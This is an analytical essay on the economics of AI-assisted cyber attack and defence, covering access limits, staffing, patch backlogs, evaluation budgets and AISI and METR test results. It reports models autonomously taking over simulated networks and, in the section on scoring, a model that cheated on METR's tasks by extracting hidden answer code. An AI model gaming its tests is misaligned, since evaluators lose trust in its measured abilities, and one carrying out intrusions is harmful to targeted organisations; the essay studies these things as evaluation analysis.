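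Restricted access therefore breaks the assumption in Lynn-Jones's imagined battle that both commanders can buy any weapon at the same price. It can shift the offence-defence balance towards defenders if developers give them access and keep attackers out. But it also creates differences among defenders. A large software company may get access while a small hospital does not, and the hospital then falls behind without having cut its security budget or made any mistake. Glaser and Kaufmann's notion of skill would not cover this loss, since the hospital is making the best choice open to it.

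An attacker whom a developer refuses access may steal an account, or wait until an open-weight model can do the same work. An analyst should therefore record whether each actor has access today and when those without it are likely to get it.

### Skilled people as a limit

An actor with plenty of chips and a capable model may still have too few people who know how to use them. Suppose a security team has enough compute to run 10,000 agents at once, but its 20 operators can each supervise only 50. The number that it can run under supervision is the smaller of two limits:

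agents in use = min(agents the compute can run, agents the staff can supervise) = min(10,000, 1,000) = 1,000

Doubling the team's compute would add nothing to its capacity, while hiring 20 more operators would double it. A team with the same staff and a tenth of the compute would be just as capable. In her reply to Valeriano for ISSF, Slayton similarly traced the cyber balance partly to opponents' relative skill in managing complex information technology.

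A shortage of trained staff has limited attackers too. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* argues that, before AI, this shortage held down the number of attacks more than any lack of vulnerable companies did. Part of its evidence is that job openings at Conti, a criminal group that extorted money from companies, required considerable knowledge and training. The paper also cites 2017 research which found that turning a flaw into a working exploit took about three weeks on average, and that researchers who find flaws stayed up to date for only about three years.

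The same money does not buy the same skill everywhere. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* points out that well-paid software jobs draw capable people away from crime. Some countries have few such jobs, so a criminal group there could probably hire a more skilled team for the same wages. Two groups with equal budgets may also face very different risks of arrest, depending on where they live and whom they attack.

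AI could narrow these differences by supplying the skill, as GPT-5.2 did when it wrote exploits in Heelan's experiment. If models can do work that once took a specialist three weeks, a group without specialists can turn money into attacks at a rate closer to that of a skilled group. Skilled groups may keep their advantage longest in work that is hard to automate, such as building a good harness, choosing targets and operating inside a live network without raising an alarm.

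### Finding flaws faster than anyone can repair them

Defenders can also lose capability after a model finds a flaw, because the finding protects nobody until somebody repairs the software, tests the repair and installs it. Suppose a company's agents find 100 flaws a month and its engineers can repair 20. After a year, the company has repaired 240 flaws and has 960 waiting. If a better model doubles the number found, the company still repairs 240 in a year and has 2,160 waiting.

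The better model still helps, because the engineers can choose the 20 most dangerous flaws from a longer list. But the gain is much smaller than the doubled search rate suggests, and a list of 2,160 unrepaired flaws would be valuable to anyone who stole it.

The backlog also means the same improvement in AI can help an attacker more than a defender. In the following invented example, AI cuts the cost of finding flaws and writing exploits by 90 per cent but leaves the cost of repairs unchanged.

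| Work on one flaw | Cost before AI | Cost with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker finds it | $1,000 | $100 |
| Attacker writes an exploit | $1,000 | $100 |
| **Attacker's total** | **$2,000** | **$200** |
| Defender finds it | $1,000 | $100 |
| Defender repairs, tests and installs | $9,000 | $9,000 |
| **Defender's total** | **$10,000** | **$9,100** |

Both sides use the same model and save the same proportion on finding the flaw. The attacker's total cost falls by 90 per cent and the defender's by 9 per cent, so the defender now pays more than 45 times as much as the attacker, up from five times. If AI also cut the cost of repairs by 90 per cent, the ratio would return to five. Agents can already write repairs, but many repairs in the contests in *Cybersecurity AI* damaged the service, which creates new work.

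### Organisations that are slow to adopt defences

Some companies convert resources into defence much better than others. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* divides them into leading-edge and trailing-edge organisations. Leading-edge organisations are willing to take responsibility for their cyber risks and can change their defences quickly. Google, for example, used AI to find a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and the flaw was fixed before the affected version was released. Trailing-edge organisations rely on old software, employ too few security staff and struggle to install updates promptly.

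These two qualities correspond roughly to the usable share and efficiency in the example of the two countries. A company unwilling to spend on security uses little of its resources, while one that is willing but depends on old software and slow approval procedures gets little for what it spends. Cheaper AI does not straightforwardly solve either problem. In a British government survey that the paper cites, only 19 per cent of businesses had given staff any cyber security training in the previous year.

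Low spending on security may be reasonable for a company. Its managers may expect attackers to ignore it, and it rarely pays for all the harm a breach causes. If criminals steal its customers' card numbers, the customers and their banks bear much of the cost. The assumption that defenders choose the best protection they can is especially misleading here, because a company may choose weak security to save its owners money.

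An analyst can learn little about the typical defender from total spending on defence. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* gives a projection of $213 billion in cyber security spending for 2025, far more than any criminal group could spend on attacks. But the largest and most careful companies have much of the best protection, and a criminal can attack somebody else.

Trailing-edge companies may do better than this suggests. Some of the leading companies' spending also protects their customers, such as small firms that use Apple devices or run their services on Google's infrastructure. Companies also tend to increase their security spending sharply after a successful attack. However, many firms have their own software and equipment that no large supplier protects, and spending after an attack comes too late to prevent the first loss. The British figures show that many businesses neglect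 basic precautions, but they do not measure how much protection a business gets for each pound it spends.

Size and technical ability do not guarantee that an organisation converts its resources well either. Microsoft had ample money, chips and engineers, but attackers linked to the Chinese government broke into its systems in 2023, and an American government review partly blamed an "inadequate" security culture.

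*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* expects AI to help attackers develop exploits sooner, so a company could install repairs faster than before and still be exposed for longer. Suppose attackers learn of a flaw when the software's supplier publishes a repair. If they need 21 days to write an exploit and the company takes 30 days to install the repair, the company is exposed for nine days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day and the company cuts its own to 14, the company is exposed for 13 days.

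## How the cost of success is measured and where the figures mislead

Estimates of how much it costs to use AI to write an exploit or break into a network come from tests. A model's score at one budget can't measure its usefulness to both poor and rich attackers.

### Five measures of the same agent

In a note of 24 July 2026, METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, set out the measures an analyst can use. They all start from a curve of an agent's score at each level of spending, and some also need a curve for people doing the same work. The score can be the share of tasks the agent completes. Spending should cover every cost of the work, including any experiments the agent runs.

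The following invented example compares two agents and a human expert on a large set of security tasks. The budget is per task and includes retries. Between adjacent rows, each doubling of the budget adds the same number of points.

| Budget per task | Agent X | Agent Y | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| $100 | 42.5% | 50% | 0% |
| $1,000 | 45% | 90% | 50% |
| $10,000 | 45% | 90% | 100% |

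METR's main measures give different verdicts on these agents, and each answers a different question about attack and defence.

| Measure | Agent X | Agent Y | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at a fixed expenditure of $10 | 40% | 10% | What can a poor attacker do? |
| Score at a fixed expenditure of $1,000 | 45% | 90% | What can a rich attacker do? |
| Expenditure at a fixed score of 60% | No budget is enough | About $180 | How much money does an attacker need to pose a stated threat? |
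| Returns to expenditure, per tenfold increase | 2.5 points | 40 points | Does the richer side gain much by outspending the other? |
| Cost relative to a human, at a score of 40% | One 63rd | One 11th | How far could AI make up for a shortage of specialists? |
| Expenditure at which humans overtake the agent | About $785 | About $6,300 | At what budget should either side hire people instead? |

X is the better agent for an attacker with $10 a task, and Y is better for one with $1,000. They perform equally well at about $63. A tester who set the budget at $10 would rank X first and miss the more serious threat from a well-funded attacker, while a tester who set it at $1,000 would miss how useful X is to a poorly funded attacker. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) make the same point about real tests in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, where they say that high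 budgets show what well-resourced actors could achieve and that low budgets show what poorer ones could.

X never reaches 60 per cent because it fails the same tasks every time. If its 40 per cent were the chance of success on a single task, and attempts were independent, two attempts at $10 each would give it a 64 per cent chance of solving that task. An analyst therefore has to find out whether a published score is the share of many tasks solved or the success rate over repeated attempts at one.

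The comparison with a human also depends on the score chosen. X reaches 40 per cent for $10, while the expert would need about $630. To reach 45 per cent, X needs $1,000 and the expert needs about $790. A report that X costs a 63rd as much as the expert would be accurate for a score of 40 per cent, but would mislead anyone who needed a slightly higher score.

Defenders may need to convert the score before using it. METR points out that going from 95 to 100 per cent reliability can be worth far more than going from 40 to 45. A defence that stops 99 per cent of attacks lets through a tenth as many as one that stops 90 per cent, although the scores differ by only nine points. METR also describes a measure that subtracts expenditure from the value of the result, much as Slayton did for attackers and defenders.

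METR (2026) had tested the last measure in the table, which it calls the expenditure horizon, a few days earlier. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR estimated that each 1 per cent improvement costs roughly $2,500 when people do the work, based on interviews with two leading contributors and a language model's estimates of the work involved. It then spent more than $10,000 on six runs by AI agents. The horizon, which is the budget at which people overtake the agents, fell between zero and $3,000. The contest has little to do with security, and the estimate of human costs is rough. The measure also gives no figure if an agent beats people at every budget.

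### Tests that understate what a model can do

A low token cap can hide much of a model's ability. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of cyber task, in a skilled person's working time, that leading models complete at a chosen success rate. At 80 per cent, this time horizon was about 2 hours with a cap of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with a cap of 50 million. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low cap cuts them off first. AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to attack The Last Ones, one of its simulated networks, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

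A low cap can also make progress look slower, because newer models make better use of large budgets. For models released over the previous year, AISI found that the trend in time horizons was about 60 per cent steeper with the 50-million cap. An analyst who used the lower cap to forecast when models could carry out a given attack would probably predict too late a date.

The best token cap for measuring capability may not be the best one for measuring cost. In joint tests, AISI and Irregular found that cost per success fell as the cap rose, then climbed again. The extra tokens at first allowed more attempts to succeed, but later they mostly prolonged attempts in which the model had already made a fatal mistake or met a problem it couldn't solve.

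AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time when capped at 2 million tokens and 30 per cent when capped at 50 million. If both rates apply to the same task and every attempt uses its full budget, a success takes an average of 40 million tokens at the lower cap and about 167 million at the higher one. The higher cap suits an attacker who gets only one chance, but one who can retry freely would do better with the lower cap.

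Weak harnesses have a similar effect. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that AISI's simple harness lowers success rates, which AISI accepts so that it can compare models over time. In METR's NanoGPT runs, the agents had constant access to a group of powerful chips and probably ran more experiments than they needed. METR expected a better harness to make each improvement much cheaper but not to raise the greatest improvement the agents could reach.

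A test also understates a model's ability once it is saturated, meaning its tasks have become too easy for the model. The longest task in AISI's set of separate cyber tasks would take a person 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with the cap of 2.5 million tokens, so AISI could tell that the model's time horizon was long but not how long. The human times are uncertain too, because AISI timed experts on little more than a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest.

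Finally, a government or developer may have a better model than the one outsiders have tested. AISI received a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview after publishing its first results. The first version had completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, and the newer one completed it in six of ten. The newer version also completed a second network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, while the first version had never completed it. With so few attempts, chance could account for part of the difference. Even so, a model's public name is not enough to identify which version somebody with private access can use.

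An actor with private access may also avoid the safeguards that make public models refuse some requests. AISI switched off these safeguards for its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which states that the results do not reflect performance with them on. Such a test better indicates what the developer or a favoured government could do than what an ordinary customer could. A test of the public version could lead an analyst to underestimate a state that has an unrestricted copy.

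### Tests that overstate what an attacker could do

Most tests of AI attacks take place on networks that nobody is defending. The cyber ranges in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* lacked active defenders and defensive tools, among other things. The tests also did not penalise the model for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but would not say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

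*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) gives some idea of how much active defence reduces attackers' success. Attacking agents succeeded 41 to 100 per cent of the time on networks without active defence, and 0 to 55 per cent of the time when AI agents defended the networks. On one group of small networks, the best defences kept attackers from every target for as little as $1.31 a session. These percentages cover networks of different sizes and several models, so analysts can't take a single reduction from them and apply it to other tests. The defending agents also made some of the same security mistakes as human teams.

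AISI designed Zero Energy as a harder target, a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra took control of the target systems in every completed run, at median costs of $168 and $429 respectively, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The network's machines had automated protection, but no people or AI agents responded to incidents. If a response team had cut GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate to 55 per cent, the highest rate attackers achieved against active defence in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, its cost per success would have risen from about $168 to about $305.

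Other conditions also helped the models. AISI had to turn off some Windows protections that didn't work in the simulation. A setup error let the models reach internal systems without first having to break in, so the $168 leaves out the cost of that step. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports AISI's view that the results show only the models' minimum capabilities. That may be right, since a better harness or a larger budget could improve the results, but entering a defended network could still cost more than $168.

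Real networks can also be easier targets than Zero Energy, which had no old or neglected systems. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the test did not prove AI could reliably enter any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own.

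Contamination, where a model has already trained on the test tasks or close copies of them, can also raise scores. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's set had only 14 tasks lasting one to four hours, the range that mattered for leading models in 2025, and that their topics were public. A developer could raise its score by training on similar material, perhaps without meaning to. METR has the same concern about NanoGPT, because OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed whether they train their models on it.

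Contamination was possible in these cases, but there is no evidence here that it changed a result. For example, it can't explain most of the success on Anthropic's smart-contract benchmark, because models did no worse on contracts that attackers exploited after the training data ended.

Testers can also give a model information that a real attacker would lack. McFadyen and colleagues let models answer repeatedly on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult expert questions. The extra answers raised scores by 25.2 percentage points when the testers told the model whether each was correct, but by only 9.3 when they did not. AISI also told models when they had succeeded in its cyber tests. An attacker who tests an exploit on a copy of the target gets the same information, but a spy who has copied a document may not know whether it is the right one. A score achieved with that feedback would therefore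 overstate the spy's chances.

### Costs that the price list leaves out

Analysts often estimate the cost of an attempt by multiplying its tokens by the provider's list price, which can give a figure that is much too high. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, or about $2.30 per million. At the $125 per million that Breunig used for Mythos, the same run would have cost more than $9,100. The gap is partly due to the models' different prices, but also arises because agents reread a great deal of text at a discount.

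The choice of token price can decide whether an agent looks cheaper than a person. At $150 an hour, the rate METR used for the NanoGPT contributors, the 20 hours of expert work on The Last Ones would cost $3,000. The newer Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. At Breunig's price, a success would cost at most about $20,800, or seven times the expert's cost. At $2.30 per million tokens, it would cost at most about $380, roughly an eighth of the expert's cost. Mythos is probably the more expensive model per token, so its true cost may lie between these figures.

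Counting only token costs can also make the total much too low. In most of METR's NanoGPT runs, experiments accounted for 70 to 90 per cent of the cost, so counting only the rest would have understated it by a factor of three to ten. A cyber attacker may similarly have to rent servers or build a copy of the target. The size of the error will vary, because some attacks need little equipment and METR's harness was wasteful.

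Human help is easy to leave out too. If a person earning $100 an hour spends six minutes checking each $10 attempt, the cost per attempt and the cost per success both double. METR's NanoGPT results needed this kind of checking. The apparent progress of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR retested their final programs, because the agents had mistaken random variation for improvement. Even for the best models, METR judged only about 70 per cent of the changes good enough for the contest's maintainer to accept. If every change cost the same, the cost per acceptable change would be over 40 per cent higher than the cost per change.

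People tend to publish successes, so the average leaves out failed attempts. METR gives this as a reason for caution about reports of AI improving algorithms. Citing the best of several successes is also misleading. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy cost about $50, less than a third of the median, but an attacker can't know in advance which run will be cheap.

The median can also mislead, because cost per success depends on the average. If ten successful runs cost $168 each and two cost $1,000 each, the median is still $168, but the average is about $307. Small samples add uncertainty. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, but at 95 per cent confidence its true success rate could be as low as 78 per cent. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs and that an unrelated fault cut short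 a twelfth. AISI was right not to count the fault as the model's failure, but a real attacker would still have paid for that run.

### How to score a model that cheats

Even with a complete record of attempts and costs, testers have to decide what counts as success. METR (2026) faced this problem in June when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer.

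METR calculated the model's time horizon, at a success rate of 50 per cent, in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. The choice also affects the model's rank. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, a horizon of 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. A horizon of 270 hours would put it far ahead of both. Discarding the attempts does not solve the problem, because it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

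METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other test scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models on software and research tasks. OpenAI supplied those other scores, so this judgement is less independent than the measurements. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

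The usual rule suits an employer who wants to know whether a model can do a long job properly. It is less suitable for assessing an attacker, who has no reason to follow the tester's rules. A model that finds hidden information by exploiting a flaw in its test has shown an ability that an intruder could use. But it has not shown that it could do the 20-hour task the tester set, because the shortcut might have taken a few minutes and might not exist elsewhere. An analyst of cyber attacks would learn more from separate results for the tasks the model completed as intended and the flaws it exploited in the test, with the cost of each.

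### What better reporting can fix

Testers could reduce several of these errors without running new tests. AISI and Irregular ask evaluators to publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, so that readers can tell a weak model from one that ran out of budget. McFadyen and colleagues want testers to report performance at a range of budgets, describe how they let models retry, and compare models at the same budgets. If testers also published every attempt and the human time it took, readers could calculate the average cost using their own prices. They could also see how the result changes depending on how cheating is treated, as METR's readers can.

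Other errors require better tests. Results from a cyber range without defenders are a poor guide to attacks on a defended network, however fully the designers describe the range, and only harder tasks can show the limits of a model that completes every existing one. *Cybersecurity AI* reports that when an attack failed, the researchers could not always tell whether the agent had missed the flaw or had found it and failed to exploit it. They recommend using systems with a complete list of known flaws. AISI plans to add active monitoring and incident response to its ranges. It will also start some attacks on the next version of Zero Energy from outside the network, which would help to estimate the cost of the step that the setup error removed.

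The cost of thorough testing limits how much of the curve testers can measure. At GPT-6 Astra's median price, 12 attempts on Zero Energy cost about $5,100 in tokens, and repeating them for ten models would cost over $50,000. AISI is therefore trying to predict performance at high budgets from cheaper runs, and to find the smallest budget at which a model stops solving new tasks. Neither method would help with a model that a foreign government keeps private, because outside testers can't run it.

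## Whether more spending keeps buying success

If a model stops solving new tasks above a certain budget, an actor who can already afford that budget gains nothing from more money. Breunig's rule, that a defender must spend more tokens finding flaws than attackers will, holds only while nobody has reached that point. The side with the larger budget wins if that point is far beyond what anyone can pay, but if most actors can afford to reach it, the side with the better model is more likely to win.

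### Sanfilippo's ceiling

Salvatore Sanfilippo, who writes as antirez, replied to Breunig in April 2026 that proof of work was the wrong comparison. In proof of work, computers guess the answer to a puzzle, and every guess has the same small chance of being right. Enough guesses will find an answer, so the side that can make more guesses eventually wins.

Sanfilippo argued that searching a program for flaws is different. A model may follow a different line of reasoning each time it reads the program, but only a limited number of these lines are worth following. After enough runs, the model has found everything it can, and finding more requires a more intelligent model rather than more runs. He concluded that better models, and faster access to them, would win.

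His example was a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that he said Mythos could understand and weaker models could not. When he tried weaker models on it, they sometimes claimed to find a problem, and occasionally identified a real one, but did not understand why it was dangerous. He added that among models too weak to understand the flaw, the stronger ones were less likely to report it because they made fewer false claims. A test that counted reported flaws without checking them could therefore rank a worse model above a better one.

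A single flaw is weak evidence for a general rule, and Sanfilippo did not say how many times he ran each model. He wrote that an inferior model would never find this flaw, even with unlimited tokens. Failed runs can't prove that, because no practical test could distinguish a model that succeeds once in a million attempts from one that never succeeds.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

The chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, where *p* is the chance that each attempt succeeds. If *p* is 0.3, ten attempts give a 97 per cent chance of at least one success, but if *p* is zero, the chance stays at zero however many attempts are made. Breunig's argument fits the first case and Sanfilippo's fits the second.

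Many tasks lie between the two. If *p* is 1 in 10,000, an actor needs about 35,000 attempts for a 97 per cent chance of success. At $10 an attempt that costs $350,000, which a state could pay and most criminals could not. If *p* is one in a billion, the same chance costs about $35 billion, so the task is out of reach in practice even though *p* is not zero.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, tested how much repeated attempts help weak models. They noted that in theory, a model that gives every possible text some chance of appearing will eventually solve every problem. On a set of programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02 per cent with one attempt each and 7.1 per cent with 10,000, but eight Pythia models solved none even with 10,000. For any single problem, 10,000 failures imply with 95 per cent confidence that *p*, the chance of success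 per attempt, is below about 0.03 per cent.

A weaker model can also be the better purchase if it gets several attempts at tasks it has some chance of completing. In a test of models that are now old, Brown and colleagues gave a cheap DeepSeek model five attempts at each of a set of software repairs, and it completed 29.6 per cent of them for $10.80 in total. GPT-4o, a stronger model, completed 24 per cent with one attempt at each, for $39.

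Most published curves combine results from many tasks, and their shape depends on how difficult those tasks are. The table shows the share of tasks solved at least once in two invented sets. In set A, half the tasks have a 30 per cent chance of success per attempt and the other half are impossible. Set B has five equal groups of tasks, with chances of 30, 3, 0.3, 0.03 and zero per cent per attempt.

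| Attempts at each task | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 7% |
| 10 | 49% | 25% |
| 100 | 50% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 64% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 79% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 80% |

Set A levels off after about ten attempts, because by then the model has solved nearly everything it can. In set B, each tenfold increase up to 1,000 attempts adds about 19 percentage points, as the model works through one group after another. Set B then levels off too, at 80 per cent. A tester who stopped at 1,000 attempts would see a steady rise and no sign of the ceiling. Sanfilippo's argument is therefore compatible with AISI's finding that success in its cyber tests rises with the logarithm of the token budget.

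An average success rate also hides the ceiling. With set A's average of 15 per cent, the formula would predict that ten attempts solve 80 per cent of the tasks, instead of 49 per cent.

A ceiling would also change how much a defender has to spend. Suppose a program has 20 flaws that a model finds with a 10 per cent chance each per run, and five that it cannot find at all. If the defender runs the model 50 times and repairs every flaw found, on average 0.1 of the 20 flaws remain. An attacker with the same model would then find almost nothing, however large the attacker's budget. But an attacker who got a better model before the defender did could find the other five.

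Extra attempts are useful only to someone who can recognise a success. When Brown and colleagues raised the number of attempts at each of a set of mathematics problems from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9 to 98.4 per cent. The automatic methods they tried for choosing one answer barely improved; the largest gain was from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent. Exploit writers avoid this difficulty by testing their work on a copy of the target.

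### Results on AISI's 32-step network

AISI's simulated company network, The Last Ones, tests these ideas on a long attack. It has about 20 undefended machines in four connected sections. The attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. Each attempt starts inside the network and has a budget of 100 million tokens.

AISI reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps. Other models followed within weeks, starting with GPT-5.5 (Digital Watch, *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*). In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 completed the network once.

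| Model | Attempts completed | Average steps reached |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 0 of 10 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5, April test | 2 of 10 | Not given |
| GPT-5.5, May test | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | Not given |

By July, four publicly released closed-weight models, which CAISI did not name, had also completed the network. The best two succeeded in six and seven out of ten attempts.

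A small improvement in a model's success rate per step can make a large difference over 32 steps. If every step had the same chance of success and the model could not retry, a 93 per cent chance per step would give a 10 per cent chance of completing the network, while a 98.4 per cent chance per step would give 60 per cent. Real agents do retry steps, so these figures only illustrate the effect.

GLM-5.2 may have reached a step it cannot complete at all. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the security skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

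Ten attempts are too few to establish that *p*, a model's true success rate, is zero. Opus 4.6 failed all ten, but at 95 per cent confidence its true rate could be as high as 26 per cent. The positive results are just as uncertain. In *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, Crosley (2026) calculates that a model that succeeds in three attempts out of ten has a 97 per cent chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts, and that a model that succeeds in one out of ten has a 65 per cent chance. But three successes in ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent, and at 7 per cent a model would succeed at least once in ten attempts only about half the time.

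### The price of completing the network

Breunig priced each attempt by Mythos Preview at $12,500. With three completions in ten:

cost per completion = $12,500 ÷ 0.3 ≈ $41,700

This is best read as an upper limit. Crosley confirmed that Breunig had priced every token at Anthropic's rate for text that Mythos wrote, five times the rate for text it read.

AISI later priced a 100-million-token attempt on the same network at about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. Mythos Preview's list prices were five times those of Opus, so Crosley put an attempt at a few hundred dollars. At five times $85, or $425, per attempt, each completion would cost about $1,400, a thirtieth of the figure based on Breunig's price. This estimate assumes that Mythos uses input and output tokens in the same proportions as Opus. AISI has not published the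 cost of any completed attempt.

At $425 an attempt, an attacker in RAND's second class, who could not afford even one at Breunig's price, could pay for 23. If each had a 30 per cent chance of success, at least one would almost certainly succeed against this undefended network. In April 2026, however, access to Mythos Preview would have been a bigger obstacle than money for such an attacker, because Anthropic was not selling the model to the public. Anyone could buy Opus 4.6, and ten attempts with it would have cost about $850, but none completed the attack in AISI's tests.

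These prices support Sanfilippo's view for this network. If GLM-5.2 really cannot pass step 11, an attacker would gain more from access to Mythos than from spending ten times as much on GLM-5.2. The comparison with Opus 4.6 is less clear. If its true success rate were 2 per cent, for example, a completion would cost about $4,250, and a modest budget would make up for the weaker model. Estimating the true rate would take a few hundred more attempts.

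Customers of the same company can also get different results depending on their access. Kassianik and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 of 117 attempts at their attack puzzles and solved 9.4 per cent of them. After OpenAI verified their account, the same model solved 87.2 per cent with the same spending limit. Other conditions may have changed between the two runs, so verification may not explain the whole difference.

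### Longer attempts or more of them

An actor with a larger budget can let each attempt run for longer, which AISI calls serial spending, or make more attempts, which it calls parallel spending. The two are not interchangeable. No model has completed the network The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so an actor who split 100 million tokens across 40 short attempts would probably fail to complete it, but might succeed by spending them all on one long attempt.

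AISI measured how fast the necessary token budget grows with task length by comparing how long people take on 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks with the fewest tokens any model needed to solve each one. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour, and billions for one that takes a week. At the per-token price of an Opus attempt on The Last Ones, a billion tokens would cost about $850. That is more than a hobbyist would spend casually but very little for a state, unless most attempts fail or the state has thousands of targets.

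Extending a single attempt eventually brings smaller returns. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) ran four agent systems on four benchmarks with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It scored them on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. Repeating independent attempts and keeping the best gains exactly 400 points for each tenfold increase in budget, because a pool of attempts ten times as large is ten times as likely to contain the best one. Every agent system kept improving up to 100 million tokens, but its gain per tenfold increase declined after an early peak. If that gain falls below 400 points, the actor would do better to start new attempts.

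The evidence is mixed on where returns end on The Last Ones. In April, AISI expected Mythos Preview to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues, who also work at AISI, tested the newer version and classed its curve as flat by that point. They counted a curve as flat if gains over the last doubling of the token budget were below 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. Some attempts had stalled, since the average was still below the full 32 steps, so the curve didn't flatten only because attempts had finished.

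Sonnet 4.5, the oldest model McFadyen and colleagues tested on this network, also levelled off, but much lower. They thought it had reached the limit of its ability. The three models released between these two were still improving at 100 million tokens.

The effect of a larger budget differs even more between subjects, so an analyst cannot assume that extra spending is as valuable in one field as in another. On AISI's separate cyber tasks, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined were still improving at 50 million tokens. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on average. On a software repair benchmark, raising it from 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 points. On HealthBench, which tests medical advice, every model levelled off within 16,000 tokens.

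### What a newer model adds

Sanfilippo's argument also implies that new models should solve tasks that their predecessors could not solve at any price. McFadyen and colleagues tested this by dividing the progress between generations into three parts:

- Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two of five attempts.
- Efficiency is the number of tokens it writes to solve a task within its reach.
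- Reliability is the share of attempts at those tasks that succeed.

Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks in the analysis and greater reliability on five, but greater efficiency on only four. On AISI's cyber tasks, reach improved mostly on the harder tasks, as Sanfilippo would expect. But efficiency also improved more clearly on the cyber tasks than on most of the other benchmarks, so newer models make attacks cheaper as well as making new ones possible.

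Some of the data behind these results came from Folkerts and colleagues' (2026) earlier AISI study of multi-step attacks. McFadyen and colleagues cite that study for the finding that differences between leading models often show most clearly at high budgets. The three-part analysis leaves out The Last Ones because a single network provides too little data to separate reach from reliability.

The three kinds of progress affect an attacker's costs differently. Suppose an attempt costs $10 and succeeds one time in five, so that a success costs $50 on average. A new model that uses half the tokens per attempt lowers the cost of a success to $25, and one that uses the same number but succeeds four times in five lowers it to $12.50. In both cases, an attacker with the old model can match the new one by spending more. If the old model never succeeds, its cost per success is infinite, and no amount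 of spending on it can match a new model that sometimes succeeds.

A count of total compute therefore captures gains in efficiency and reliability reasonably well, since both are equivalent to having more compute, but it misses gains in reach. Cost per success shows gains in reach only if somebody tests the task again with the new model. These gains are also abrupt, so they cannot be predicted from the trend in past prices.

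On tasks that DeepSeek V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, AISI put the cost per task at $0.28 for DeepSeek and $12.50 for Opus. An attacker who needed only those tasks would get about 45 times as much for its money with DeepSeek. But on The Last Ones, DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far than Sonnet 4.5, and its very low price per attempt did not help it finish.

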